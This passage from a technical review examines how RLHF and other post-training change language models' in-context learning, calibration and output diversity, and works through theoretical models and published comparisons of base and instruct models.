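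Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood and the ideal tuned model is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, then $e^r$ is that probability, and the ideal tuned model writes what the reference model would write, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Halving $\beta$ squares the probability, as if two independent judges both had to approve the text.

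On this view the penalty is essential. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also note that comparable results come from a method that minimises a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

Their Bayesian update happens during training, so it is separate from any update the model makes within a prompt. Evidence that a model performs one well is not evidence that it performs the other well.

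Real training may also stop far from the optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit KL penalties often have about the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. PPO, the algorithm commonly used for RLHF, already limits the size of each step.

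### Reweighting tasks and the answers within them

Suppose the reference model is a mixture of tasks, as in Ortega and colleagues' derivation, so that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$. Let $A_z(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x,z)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the average boost that the reward gives to task $z$'s answers. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\sum_z\;\underbrace{\frac{p(z\mid x)\,A_z(x)}{Z(x)}}_{\text{new weight of the task}}\;\underbrace{\frac{p(y\mid x,z)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{A_z(x)}}_{\text{new answers within the task}}.$$

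Suppose that, given the moon-landing prompt, there is an 80% chance that the task is writing an encyclopedia entry and a 20% chance that it is teaching a child. In either task, short and long answers are equally likely. If the reward multiplies the weight of both teaching answers by 4 and leaves the encyclopedia answers alone, the two tasks become equally likely, and the mix of short and long answers within each stays the same. If the reward instead multiplies the weight of the short teaching answer by 6 and the long one by 2, the tasks again become equally likely because the average multiplier is still 4, but three quarters of the teaching answers are now short.

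The answers within a task keep their old proportions only if they all earn the same reward, which means that the reward depends on the task alone. Preference fine-tuning is then a pure change of task prior. (Where tasks share answers, one could contrive a reward that has the same overall effect as a new prior, but human ratings are unlikely to take that form.)

A labeller who compares two answers to one request is often comparing two attempts at the same task. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model assigns it a probability of 80%. A text predictor might answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, but a labeller would likely prefer "probably" every time. Training on that preference changes how the model answers within the task, so that it no longer picks between "yes" and "no" at random, even though it is still uncertain about the claim.

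Preference training could also only sharpen the reference distribution. If labellers tend to favour answers that are already probable under the reference model, the reward might equal $c\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for some positive constant $c$. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+c/\beta}$. When $c$ equals $\beta$, this squares and renormalises the probabilities, so a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 69–31.

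The derivation doesn't determine how a network will respond to prompts outside training, because it treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. Two networks could match the optimum on every training prompt and still respond in opposite ways to flipped labels in new prompts. Predicting their behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how the change generalises. The simplest is that fine-tuning changes the prior over tasks on all prompts and leaves the inference procedure intact.

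### A late learner and a damaged one

The two-coin example shows what this assumption implies. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the prior of the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.001, making the odds 999 to 1 against it. Each head still multiplies the odds in its favour by 4, so five heads in a row bring them to 1,024 to 999, or about even. From then on, the forecasts almost exactly match the original ones, but with a delay of five heads. Because a 0.8 coin also produces tails, its heads outnumber its tails by only 0.6 per toss on average, so the delay would typically be about eight tosses.

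For comparison, the table includes two damaged learners that keep the original prior. The slow learner multiplies the odds by 2 for each head instead of 4. The forgetful learner halves its accumulated log-odds before adding the evidence from each new head, which is similar to the forgetting in Gupta and colleagues' coin experiment.

| Heads in a row | Original forecast of heads | Prior cut to 0.001 | Slow learner | Forgetful learner |
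|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.201 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.209 | 0.680 | 0.733 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.504 | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.791 | 0.798 | 0.764 |
| 20 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.765 |

The changed prior delays the learning curve but does not change its shape or ceiling. The slow learner has a flatter curve, and the forgetful learner has a lower ceiling however many examples it sees. The effect of preference fine-tuning could therefore be tested by giving the base and tuned models increasing numbers of examples of an unusual rule, then checking whether the tuned model's curve is delayed, is flatter, or has a lower ceiling.

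The test needs long prompts, because in a short one a changed prior can look the same as a lost ability. After two heads, the predictor with the changed prior is much further from the original than either damaged learner, even though its inference is intact. If the prior fell to $10^{-30}$, recovery would take about 50 heads.

A lower ceiling is also ambiguous, because the tuned model might still identify the task but answer differently within it. For example, it could correctly identify the 0.8 coin but predict heads every time because heads is more likely, which would make its forecasts badly calibrated. A test would have to distinguish this from a failure to identify the coin, for instance by asking the model which coin it is seeing.

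### One agent in place of many

The writer Gwern Branwen proposed a more drastic theory in an online discussion of RLHF. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Web text comes from a great variety of people and other sources, so a model has to infer which of them produced a text in order to predict it well.
2. Preference training rewards the model for being one particular agent, which the reward model defines by blending all the labellers' ratings.
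3. A network that trains on only one task can simply learn that task, and gains nothing from a procedure for working out which task it faces.
4. Preference training therefore removes the need for meta-learning, and the model behaves as if every prompt began with a label for that one agent.

Under this theory, fine-tuning removes uncertainty about who is writing but not about events such as a coin toss. A tuned model could therefore still produce random numbers when imitating a computer program, because every agent would expect the program to behave the same way.

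The first premise is close to Ortega and colleagues' theorem, with authors as the hidden tasks. The second is partly right. Korbak and colleagues report that labellers in the InstructGPT study agreed only 72% of the time, so the ratings came from people with different preferences. But a standard reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who rated it. If two labellers disagree about the same pair of answers, the prompt doesn't indicate whose preference applies, so the model cannot benefit from inferring a labeller's taste.

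One agent can still have many tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes using prompts from labellers and users of OpenAI's API to train models to follow users' intentions on a wide range of tasks. A good translation gets a high reward when the user wants a translation and a low one when the user wants a story, so the model still has to infer the task from the prompt. It no longer needs to infer whether a careful expert or a careless forum user is writing, because the reward favours much the same author for both tasks.

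The narrower argument that remains is that if most training prompts state the task outright, the model gets plenty of practice at following instructions but little at learning rules from examples. Whether the need for in-context learning disappears depends on how many training prompts require it.

The last step also assumes that a model loses an ability it no longer needs, but training does not automatically remove unnecessary mechanisms. Singh and colleagues' small networks did lose in-context learning when they could solve the task without it, but they trained for far longer on far less varied data. A language model might keep the inference procedure intact while having a strong prior for one agent.

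The KL formula supports this milder outcome, because no agent's weight falls to zero when rewards are finite and $\beta$ is positive. If $\beta$ is 1 and an agent's answers all earn 10 points less than the other agents' answers, the odds in its favour fall by a factor of about 22,000. In the coin example, a little over seven heads would offset this. Branwen allowed for this by describing the full collapse as the result of enough training with a weaker KL constraint.

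As a remedy, Branwen also suggested attaching an identifying number to each labeller's ratings. Suppose 100 labellers each choose a number from 1 to 10, and their choices are spread evenly. A model trained without identifiers may settle on one safe number, whereas identifiers let it learn what each labeller chose. If a prompt then specifies labeller 101, a new labeller, the model's best response is to spread its probability across all ten numbers. The identifiers turn one task back into many, so by the third premise they should restore the benefit of inference.

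### When reinforcement learning trains a learner

Reinforcement learning can produce an agent that itself learns. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) describes this as RL-squared, in which one reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent's weights and the agent comes to run another in its activations. For example, an agent trained on many different mazes may become able to explore a new one, notice what works and change its route while its weights stay fixed.

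The post lists four conditions for this to happen:

- The agent's observations carry information about reward.
- They also carry information about its past actions.
- The agent has a memory that lasts through the task.
- It trains on a distribution of tasks.

The last condition matters because an agent with only one task could learn a fixed sequence of actions. The two theories share this principle, which is Branwen's third premise, but differ over whether the training contains enough variety. Conjecture argues that it nearly always does, since even a single maze is a small distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random positions. Conjecture admits that this point is somewhat pedantic and blurs the line between running an inner algorithm and merely adapting during a task.

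Preference fine-tuning of a chat model appears to meet three of the conditions, because the context serves as memory, it contains the model's own earlier words, and the prompts vary. The first condition is more doubtful, because when training consists of single answers, each answer is scored after it is complete and the model never receives the score as input. The prompt contains clues about what will score well, but the model cannot try an answer, observe the result and try again. Long conversations come closer, because a user may say that the last answer was wrong.

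Ordinary single-turn RLHF does little to train a model to learn by trial and error. Reinforcement learning with several attempts and visible feedback would do much more, whether the reward came from preferences or from a verifiable check. Because reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken in-context learning, any loss after RLHF would have to come from the particular prompts and rewards.

### Mode collapse and its correction

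Much of the early interest in these theories came from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. Mode collapse is a strong bias towards a few answers or patterns. The post compared davinci, a GPT-3 base model, with the tuned model text-davinci-002. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model gave almost the same reply each time, namely that there is no one answer to the question. Many tokens in the reply had a probability above 99%.

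When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The tuned model put much more probability on 97 than on other numbers. Rewording the prompt changed its most likely number, which often had a probability between about 10% and 70%. Its ranking of the numbers was generally unrelated to davinci's, which is evidence against the idea that training only sharpened the original distribution.

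Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities during sampling, did not restore the variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon became nonsense, and even before that it followed the usual template. Branwen's page *Generative AI mode collapse* notes that repeated sampling helps less when all the samples are alike. This affects any measure of capability that allows many attempts, because extra attempts don't help a model that always gives the same wrong answer.

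Some prompts restored variety. When the model had to imitate a Python interpreter, its random numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's. It also described the shapes of letters fairly accurately after a few-shot prompt whose examples each took a different approach, though another user's earlier attempts had produced nonsense. The Python result fits both a changed prior and Branwen's theory. The letter result fits a changed prior better, because the examples moved the model away from its default. But both are single cases that janus found by trying different prompts.

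The post originally blamed RLHF, and its title ended with "due to RLHF". It now opens with a correction, because janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. In a reply to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a reader passed on OpenAI's description of the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The later text-davinci-003 was the RLHF model, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* also reports. Coda-Forno and colleagues also used text-davinci-002 in their main experiments, so those experiments don't directly show how a model behaves after RLHF.

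RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Another reply quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike as saying that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, supervised training on their outputs could have reproduced their behavior. The post also cites other cases that seem to involve reinforcement learning. In one, OpenAI researchers trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties.

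A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003 on some of the same prompts. The preference for 97 did not appear, and the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models' across four prompts. The post suggests this may be because the KL penalty limits how far a model's entropy can move from the reference model's, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such term. It adds that the limit may be too loose to matter.

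Readers objected that the comparison used davinci, although the base model for both tuned versions was code-davinci-002, and the post then added that model. They also pointed out that next-token entropy can miss the effect, because a model may vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding. One reader found text-davinci-003's poems much less varied than those of text-davinci-002. The post also mentions that, according to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, RLHF made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated.

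Together, these posts show that fine-tuning on human judgements can narrow a model's outputs, and that supervised training alone can do this. They do not isolate the effect of RLHF, and they provide little evidence about in-context learning because nearly all the tests concern what a model does by default.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) offers an explanation of the narrowing that does not depend on the labellers' tastes. To write a long, coherent answer, an agent has to predict roughly what it will write later, whereas a predictor of web text has to preserve all the uncertainty about how a document might continue. The paper argues that these aims conflict, and that training a model to act therefore probably makes some loss of predictive ability inevitable. As evidence, it reports that tuned models repeat certain phrases across many samples for the same prompt and appear to build their answers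 around them.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed the broader "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats and styles to use with users. The paper's model was fine-tuned only with supervised learning, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, so applying the hypothesis to preference fine-tuning is an extrapolation.

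The hypothesis resembles the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's prior, except that the prior is over styles of response rather than tasks. Branwen similarly claimed that a base model, given suitable examples or fine-tuning, could do anything its RLHF version can. But the hypothesis mostly concerns what fine-tuning adds. Even if it is entirely correct about where a model's skills come from, fine-tuning could still make some of them harder to use.

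Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to prove a version of the claim in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*. They define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero. Since the KL formula only multiplies the reference model's probabilities, RLHF cannot create a capacity that the base model lacked. This follows from their definition, but the definition is too broad, because a standard language model gives every string some positive probability. Every base model would therefore already have the capacity to answer every question.

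The formula also allows a reward advantage of about $28\beta$ to raise a correct answer from odds of one in a trillion to even odds. In practice, RLHF scores only the answers that the model generates, and a model would have to generate around a trillion answers to find this one. If RLHF rarely produces new abilities, limited sampling is a more plausible reason than a mathematical limit.

### Predictions

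More than one of these theories could be true, since fine-tuning might both change a model's prior over tasks and narrow its answers within each task. The table lists what each theory would predict if it described the main effect.

| Theory | What training changes | Effect of more examples in the prompt | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed task prior | The starting weight of each task | The tuned model adapts late, then follows the base model's curve | A flatter curve or lower ceiling in long prompts, even when the model's answers reflect what it has inferred |
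| Changed answers within tasks | How the model responds once it has identified the task | The model identifies the task as before but keeps its tuned style or excess confidence | The same spread of answers as the base model once the task is clear |
| Single agent, strong form | The procedure for inferring who is writing | Examples of other writers have little effect, however many there are | Full recovery after a delay |
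| RL-squared | The ability to learn from feedback, if training rewards it | The tuned model learns faster from its own successes and failures | No gain on new tasks after training that meets all four conditions |
| Conflict between predicting and acting | How much uncertainty about later text the model preserves | Its predictions of ordinary text stay too narrow | A model that writes coherent long answers and predicts text as well as its base model |
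| Superficial alignment | Mainly format and style | A base model with suitable examples can match the tuned model | A skill that the base model lacks even with generous prompting and sampling |

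## Comparisons of released base and post-trained models

Developers often release a base model together with a post-trained version, usually called an "instruct" or "chat" model. Researchers can give both the same few-shot prompts and compare the results, even for models they could not afford to train themselves. But the post-trained model has usually gone through several stages of post-training, so a difference between the two may not be caused by preference fine-tuning.

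Suppose a developer applies SFT, preference fine-tuning and RLVR in that order. Let $S_0$ be the base model's score on some test, and let $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ be the scores after each stage. The total change is

$$S_3-S_0=(S_1-S_0)+(S_2-S_1)+(S_3-S_2).$$

Comparing released base and post-trained models shows only the total change across SFT and preference fine-tuning. A fall of 5 points could combine a fall of 8 in SFT with a rise of 3 in preference fine-tuning, or it could come entirely from preference fine-tuning. Testing checkpoints from between the stages would separate the two effects, but İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Instruct Models for Free* that developers rarely release them. Many studies call the whole sequence "instruction tuning", which makes it sound like a single treatment. Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip comparison also can't separate the effects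 of the stages.

### Changes that leave the learning procedure intact

A post-trained model can do worse on few-shot prompts even if it learns from examples as well as before, and one possible reason is format. Chat models use a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. A model may handle examples differently inside these markers, or write a friendly sentence where the test requires one word.

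Tuning can also change a model's calibration. Suppose the base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and tuning squares and renormalises them, which gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. If the third answer is right, the log loss rises from 1.61 to 2.25. This kind of sharpening doesn't change which answer is most probable, so it can raise a model's loss but can't lower its accuracy.

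A changed prior can do both on short prompts, because the model adapts late, as in the coin example.

### Two uses of in-context learning

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of in-context learning. In capability elicitation, the examples help the model apply knowledge it already has, as when a few labelled film reviews show a base model that it should classify sentiment. In-context steerability means using information in the prompt to override prior expectations and match a new distribution. An example is predicting how a particular person will answer a survey question, given their earlier answers. The model has to consider many kinds of person at first and narrow them down as it sees more answers.

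The distinction is similar to the one between task recognition and task learning, but not identical. A model could predict someone's survey answers by recognising a familiar type of person, without learning a new rule. Steerability tests therefore measure how well a model revises its expectations, which may or may not require a procedure that works on unfamiliar tasks.

To measure steerability, the researchers assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. The tasks include predicting individuals' opinions, continuing lists of interchangeable texts, and predicting draws from random distributions. They tested the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, giving them as many examples as fit in about 1,000 tokens. For comparison, they ran the same experiment on eight datasets that test general capabilities.

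| Test | Worse after post-training | No significant change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, accuracy (76 comparisons) | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steerability, loss on the same kind of task (75) | 61 | 11 | 3 |
| Steerability, loss on free text (144) | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| General capabilities, accuracy (24) | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(The published counts in the first and last rows add up to one less than their totals.) Two of the seven improvements in steerability came from predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what preference fine-tuning trains a model to do.

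Sorensen and colleagues conclude that examples can still elicit capabilities in post-trained models, but that these models struggle when the examples should override their priors. The evidence for the first claim is weaker, since a post-trained model may no longer need the examples in a general capability test and could score well without using them.

### How much accuracy and confidence changed

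On the five held-out multiple-choice tasks, the base and post-trained models had almost the same average accuracy, but their losses differed much more. For example, Gemma's accuracy at predicting people's answers to the World Values Survey fell from 42.1% to 40.4% after post-training, while its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. If these losses use natural logarithms, the probability Gemma typically gave to a person's actual answer fell from 22% to less than 2%.

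Much of this is overconfidence. The researchers sorted predictions into ten bins by the model's confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. On the survey, Gemma's error rose from 0.015 to 0.223, so its confidence went from about 1.5 percentage points away from its accuracy to about 22. Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated after post-training on all five held-out tasks. Llama was better calibrated on four of the five, which suggests that the damage depends on the developer's methods and is not inevitable.

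Calibration can therefore explain much of the rise in loss but not the 35 falls in accuracy. Format is also less likely to explain those falls, because the researchers tried three prompt styles on each post-trained model and kept the best result. A changed prior would explain them well. But the scores average over every number of examples from one up to the limit, which on some tasks was only two, so we can't use them to tell whether a model learns late or learns badly.

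Sorensen and colleagues offer three explanations but test none of them. Post-training may create priors so strong that examples rarely override them, rely too heavily on tasks with a single right answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. They also suggest that reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the single highest-reward output, and they leave comparing the SFT and reinforcement learning stages to later work.

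In two further experiments, the researchers tested the models' default behavior by giving them no examples and asking for distributions, such as how a population would answer an opinion question. They then measured how far the models' probabilities were from the true ones. The post-trained model was further away than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on draws from an urn, although the paper states that the result holds for all tasks.

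They also wrote 22 requests that each have many valid answers, drew 100 answers to each, and used a program to count the distinct valid ones. Given a description and three examples, base models produced an average of 44 distinct valid answers and post-trained models 21. With only the description, base models produced 6, because most of their answers were invalid, and post-trained models produced 12. The results of any comparison that uses repeated sampling therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

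### Training a model to be steerable

The alternative method, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of supervised fine-tuning. Each training sequence contains a task description $z$ and a shuffled list of inputs and outputs from that task, and the model minimises

$$-\sum_j \log p_\theta\big(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j\big).$$

This is nearly the objective that Kirsch and colleagues use to define meta-learning. Training on the first output teaches the model to cover everything that fits the description, and training on later outputs teaches it to revise its predictions as it sees more examples. Because the order is random, unlike in ordinary text, training also encourages the model to treat the examples as interchangeable.

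The method mostly preserved steerability when applied to base models, and sometimes improved it. On the held-out multiple-choice tasks, accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, improved in three and worsened in two, while loss improved in 14. The resulting models performed about as well as base models on general capabilities, and usually worse than the developers' post-trained versions. The method therefore does not yet produce a model that is both good at chat and steerable.

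To test whether a model can regain lost steerability, the researchers also started from the post-trained weights. The table scales each average so that the standard method, which starts from the base model, scores 1.00.

| Model | Multiple-choice loss | Multiple-choice accuracy | Free-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Post-trained | 2.62 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Spectrum Tuning from base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
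| Spectrum Tuning from post-trained | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

After this training on 38,800 sequences, the post-trained models had a lower multiple-choice loss than the original base models and had closed about five sixths of the gap in free-text loss. The training therefore undid most of the effect of post-training. This doesn't prove that the ability had remained intact, since the training could have taught it again.

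A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the format from that of the steerability tasks. The researchers trained base models on 3,900 sequences in the same layout but with ordinary capability tasks. The multiple-choice loss fell to 1.03, the same as with 3,900 sequences of steerability tasks. So most of the improvement over the base model on this measure seems to come from practice with the layout or with few-shot prompts in general.

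On the test of matching distributions, training on capability tasks raised the average divergence from 0.083 to 0.111, while training on steerability tasks raised it only to 0.086. The increase from capability tasks happened without any preference fine-tuning, and it gives some support to the idea that training on single right answers makes a model worse at representing a range of answers.

### An exact answer for unfamiliar programs

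Nobody knows the ideal prediction for most few-shot prompts, so a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) avoids this problem by using a tiny programming language with five instructions, which move left or right along a row of bits, flip a bit, and open or close a loop. Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and recorded the outputs.

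Each program $p$ receives a prior weight $w(p)=2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is a code length in bits that is greater for longer programs. (The weights used to score models also penalise slow programs.) After a set of examples $E$, the ideal probability that a new input $x$ produces output $s$ is

$$P(s\mid x,E)=\frac{\text{total weight of programs that fit } E \text{ and output } s \text{ for } x}{\text{total weight of programs that fit } E}.$$

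For example, suppose three programs fit the examples, with code lengths of 5, 7 and 7 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1. If the shortest program outputs 01 for the new input and the other two output 10, the ideal prediction gives 01 a probability of 2/3.

The benchmark has two kinds of task for language models. In induction, the prompt shows inputs and outputs of a hidden program, and the model predicts the output for another input. In continuation, the model is given part of an output and assigns probabilities to a 0, a 1 or the end. A fidelity score measures how close the model's probabilities are to the ideal ones. A perfect match scores 1 and the worst possible predictor scores 0. A "keystroke" predictor that always assigns equal probabilities to 0, 1 and the end scores 0.5.

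Nearly every model was less faithful to the reference than the keystroke predictor, including some that answered up to 92% of the induction questions correctly. For two families, Ozelim and Zenil could compare a base model with instruct and reasoning versions of the same size.

| Model and measure | Base | Instruct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, fidelity | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
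| Qwen3 30B-A3B, fidelity | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Ministral 3 14B, solved tasks lost | 9 | 39 | 54 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, solved tasks lost | 35 | 60 | 69 |

In both families, fidelity was clearly lower in the instruct models than in the base models, while accuracy was about the same. The lower rows show how often adding an example turned a correct answer into a wrong one as the number of examples increased from zero to eight on 120 tasks.

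An ideal predictor can also lose a correct answer after seeing another example. Suppose the true program has a probability of 30% and outputs 01, one rival with 30% also outputs 01, and another with 40% outputs 10. The best answer is 01, with a total probability of 60%. If the next example rules out the first rival, the true program's probability rises to 43%, but the best answer becomes 10. The ideal predictor lost 46 correct answers in this way, always at the first or second example, and recovered all of them by the eighth.

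Ozelim and Zenil interpret the increase in lost answers as a sign that alignment tuning makes models less able to hold on to a hypothesis. Sharpening alone would not raise the count, because the count does not depend on the model's exact probabilities. A changed prior could raise it by keeping wrong programs plausible for longer, but could not explain losses after the examples have left only one possible answer. The totals do not separate these late losses from earlier ones. They also rose again in the reasoning versions, whose extra training may not have involved preferences.

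### Endings, prompts and an undisclosed prior

The fall in fidelity is weaker evidence of worse learning than it first appears. Ozelim and Zenil separated the continuation score into predicting whether an output ends and predicting the next bit, and found that endings accounted for 89% of the divergence. Model rankings based on endings alone had a correlation of 0.97 with rankings based on the full score, compared with 0.18 for rankings based on bits alone. They therefore interpret the difference between base and instruct models as a difference in predicting endings.

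Chat training could plausibly affect how a model predicts the end of an output without affecting its inference, because a chat model has to learn when to end its turn. Among models accessed through an API, the median model assigned a 44% probability to the output ending before the first bit, although no output could end there. Ozelim and Zenil suspect that learned end-of-turn behavior carries over to the task, but they did not test this.

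The reference also predicts endings badly on this test. It gives an average 82% chance of ending after two bits, although the researchers selected only outputs of at least three bits. Its loss on the actual continuations was 2.65 bits per token, compared with 1.59 for the keystroke predictor. A model could therefore match the reference less closely and predict the data better.

Prompt format had about as large an effect as post-training. Giving the Ministral reasoning model plain text instead of its usual template raised its fidelity by 0.09 and its accuracy from 26.0% to 28.4%. In the same family, fidelity fell by 0.08 from the base model to the instruct model. Changing the template raised other models' scores even more, but only because their output degraded to nearly uniform probabilities, which score better than confident errors.

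The prompt also did not specify the reference prior. It mentioned one fixed program but not the language, the preference for short programs or the limit on their length. A model with a different but reasonable prior over programs would lose points even if it updated that prior perfectly. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge this and propose repeating the test with the language and prior disclosed. If the gap between base and instruct models then disappeared, it was probably caused by a difference in priors.

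### Scaling back instruction tuning

İrsoy and colleagues adjusted the strength of post-training instead of comparing only its two endpoints. They took the difference between the instruct weights $W_I$ and the base weights $W_B$, and added back a fraction of it:

$$W_\lambda=W_B+\lambda\,(W_I-W_B).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the instruct model. The experiments varied $\lambda$ between these values in steps of 1/8, using 18 open models and 21 few-shot tasks, including classification, question answering and reading comprehension.

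The base model had the higher average score in nine of the 18 pairs and the instruct model in the other nine. The best strength was always below 1, the strength of the instruct model, and in 17 pairs an intermediate version outperformed both the base and instruct models. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 as an instruct model and 61.9 at half strength.

At the adjustment strength that was best for few-shot tasks, the models did worse on AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares their answers to open-ended requests with GPT-4's. Their win rates fell by 0.9 to 16.6 percentage points. A milder adjustment sometimes improved few-shot scores with little loss in win rate. At five eighths strength, Llama 2 70B's few-shot score rose by 5.9%, almost to the base model's level, while its win rate fell by at most 1% of its original value.

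This is good evidence that full-strength post-training is rarely best for few-shot tasks, although choosing the best of nine strengths on the same benchmark somewhat exaggerates the gain. It is weaker evidence about learning, because most of these tasks are familiar and the examples therefore mainly identify the task and its answer format. The even split between base and instruct models agrees with Sorensen and colleagues' results on general capabilities.

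Format could explain part of the improvement, because the researchers had to extract some answers from generated text, which is harder when replies are long and conversational. On other tasks they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, which avoids this problem. A better score at half strength doesn't show that the instruct model still had the missing ability, since the adjustment partly restores the base model's weights. The curve also doesn't show which training stage caused the loss, because the intermediate models never existed during training.

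### Finding information in the prompt

A model has to retrieve information from its prompt before it can learn from examples there. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this retrieval ability in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* by hiding a sentence in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asking a question about it. They compared base and instruct versions of eight open models from five families, with 400 tests for each.

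Most instruct models did worse than their base versions when the prompt used the chat template, but largely recovered without it. In the most extreme case, the base model retrieved all the keywords, while its instruct version retrieved 85% with the template and 99% without it. The instruct model therefore still had the ability, but used it less reliably with the template.

Wang and colleagues found that the models paid less attention to the same text when the template marked it as the user's. Artificially raising that attention partly restored scores, from 92.1% to 93.8% in Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 95.8% without the template. It also slightly lowered scores on questions that required arithmetic on the retrieved facts. The researchers do not think attention fully explains the template's effect.

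They suggest that models learn to neglect the user's text by training on examples they can answer without it. By their measure, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, depended strongly on the context. The effect of SFT varied greatly with the data used. Llama 2 7B retrieved 34% of the keywords after SFT on ShareGPT, but 98.5% when SFT used another collection, UltraChat, instead.

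Marking the context-dependent examples with a special token during SFT and adding that token again in the test raised the ShareGPT figure from 34% to 70%. The model's general chat quality score fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, though chat quality improved in several other runs.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model remembers

Models find a sentence in the prompt more easily than they accept one that contradicts their pretraining. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model follows the prompt when the two conflict. One test supplies a passage implying that the capital of France is Lyon and then asks for the capital. Another asks the model to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with a phrase ending in "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". Like tests with flipped labels, these require the model to override a strong expectation,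 but the prompt contains the new information, so the model doesn't have to infer a rule.

One study tracked Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B throughout supervised fine-tuning on three instruction datasets. Reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks continued to improve. In Llama 2 7B, reliance rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown a slight increase and missed the larger rise and the fall between them.

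To find out why models came to rely less on context, Goyal and colleagues removed different examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. For questions about capitals, reliance on context still fell when they removed examples that mentioned countries or capitals, and when they kept only examples that came with a context. But reliance hardly fell when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the context.

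They attribute this to a change during training in which examples most influence the weights. With log loss, the push towards a correct answer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the answer's current probability. Suppose at first $p$ is 0.1 for examples that need the context and 0.6 for those the model could answer from memory. The pushes are 0.9 and 0.4, so the model mainly learns to read the context. Later, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.8, with pushes of 0.05 and 0.2. The examples the model can answer from memory now have the larger push, and it can lower its loss on them by shifting attention from the context to the subject of the question. The researchers prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions.

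Adding examples that contradict known facts helped on similar tests, such as altered biographies, but not on the altered quotations. In the Alpaca experiment, these examples also lowered accuracy on an ordinary reading test from 76% to 62%. The model seems to have learned to rely less on its memory in one kind of text, but not to weigh the prompt against its memory in general.

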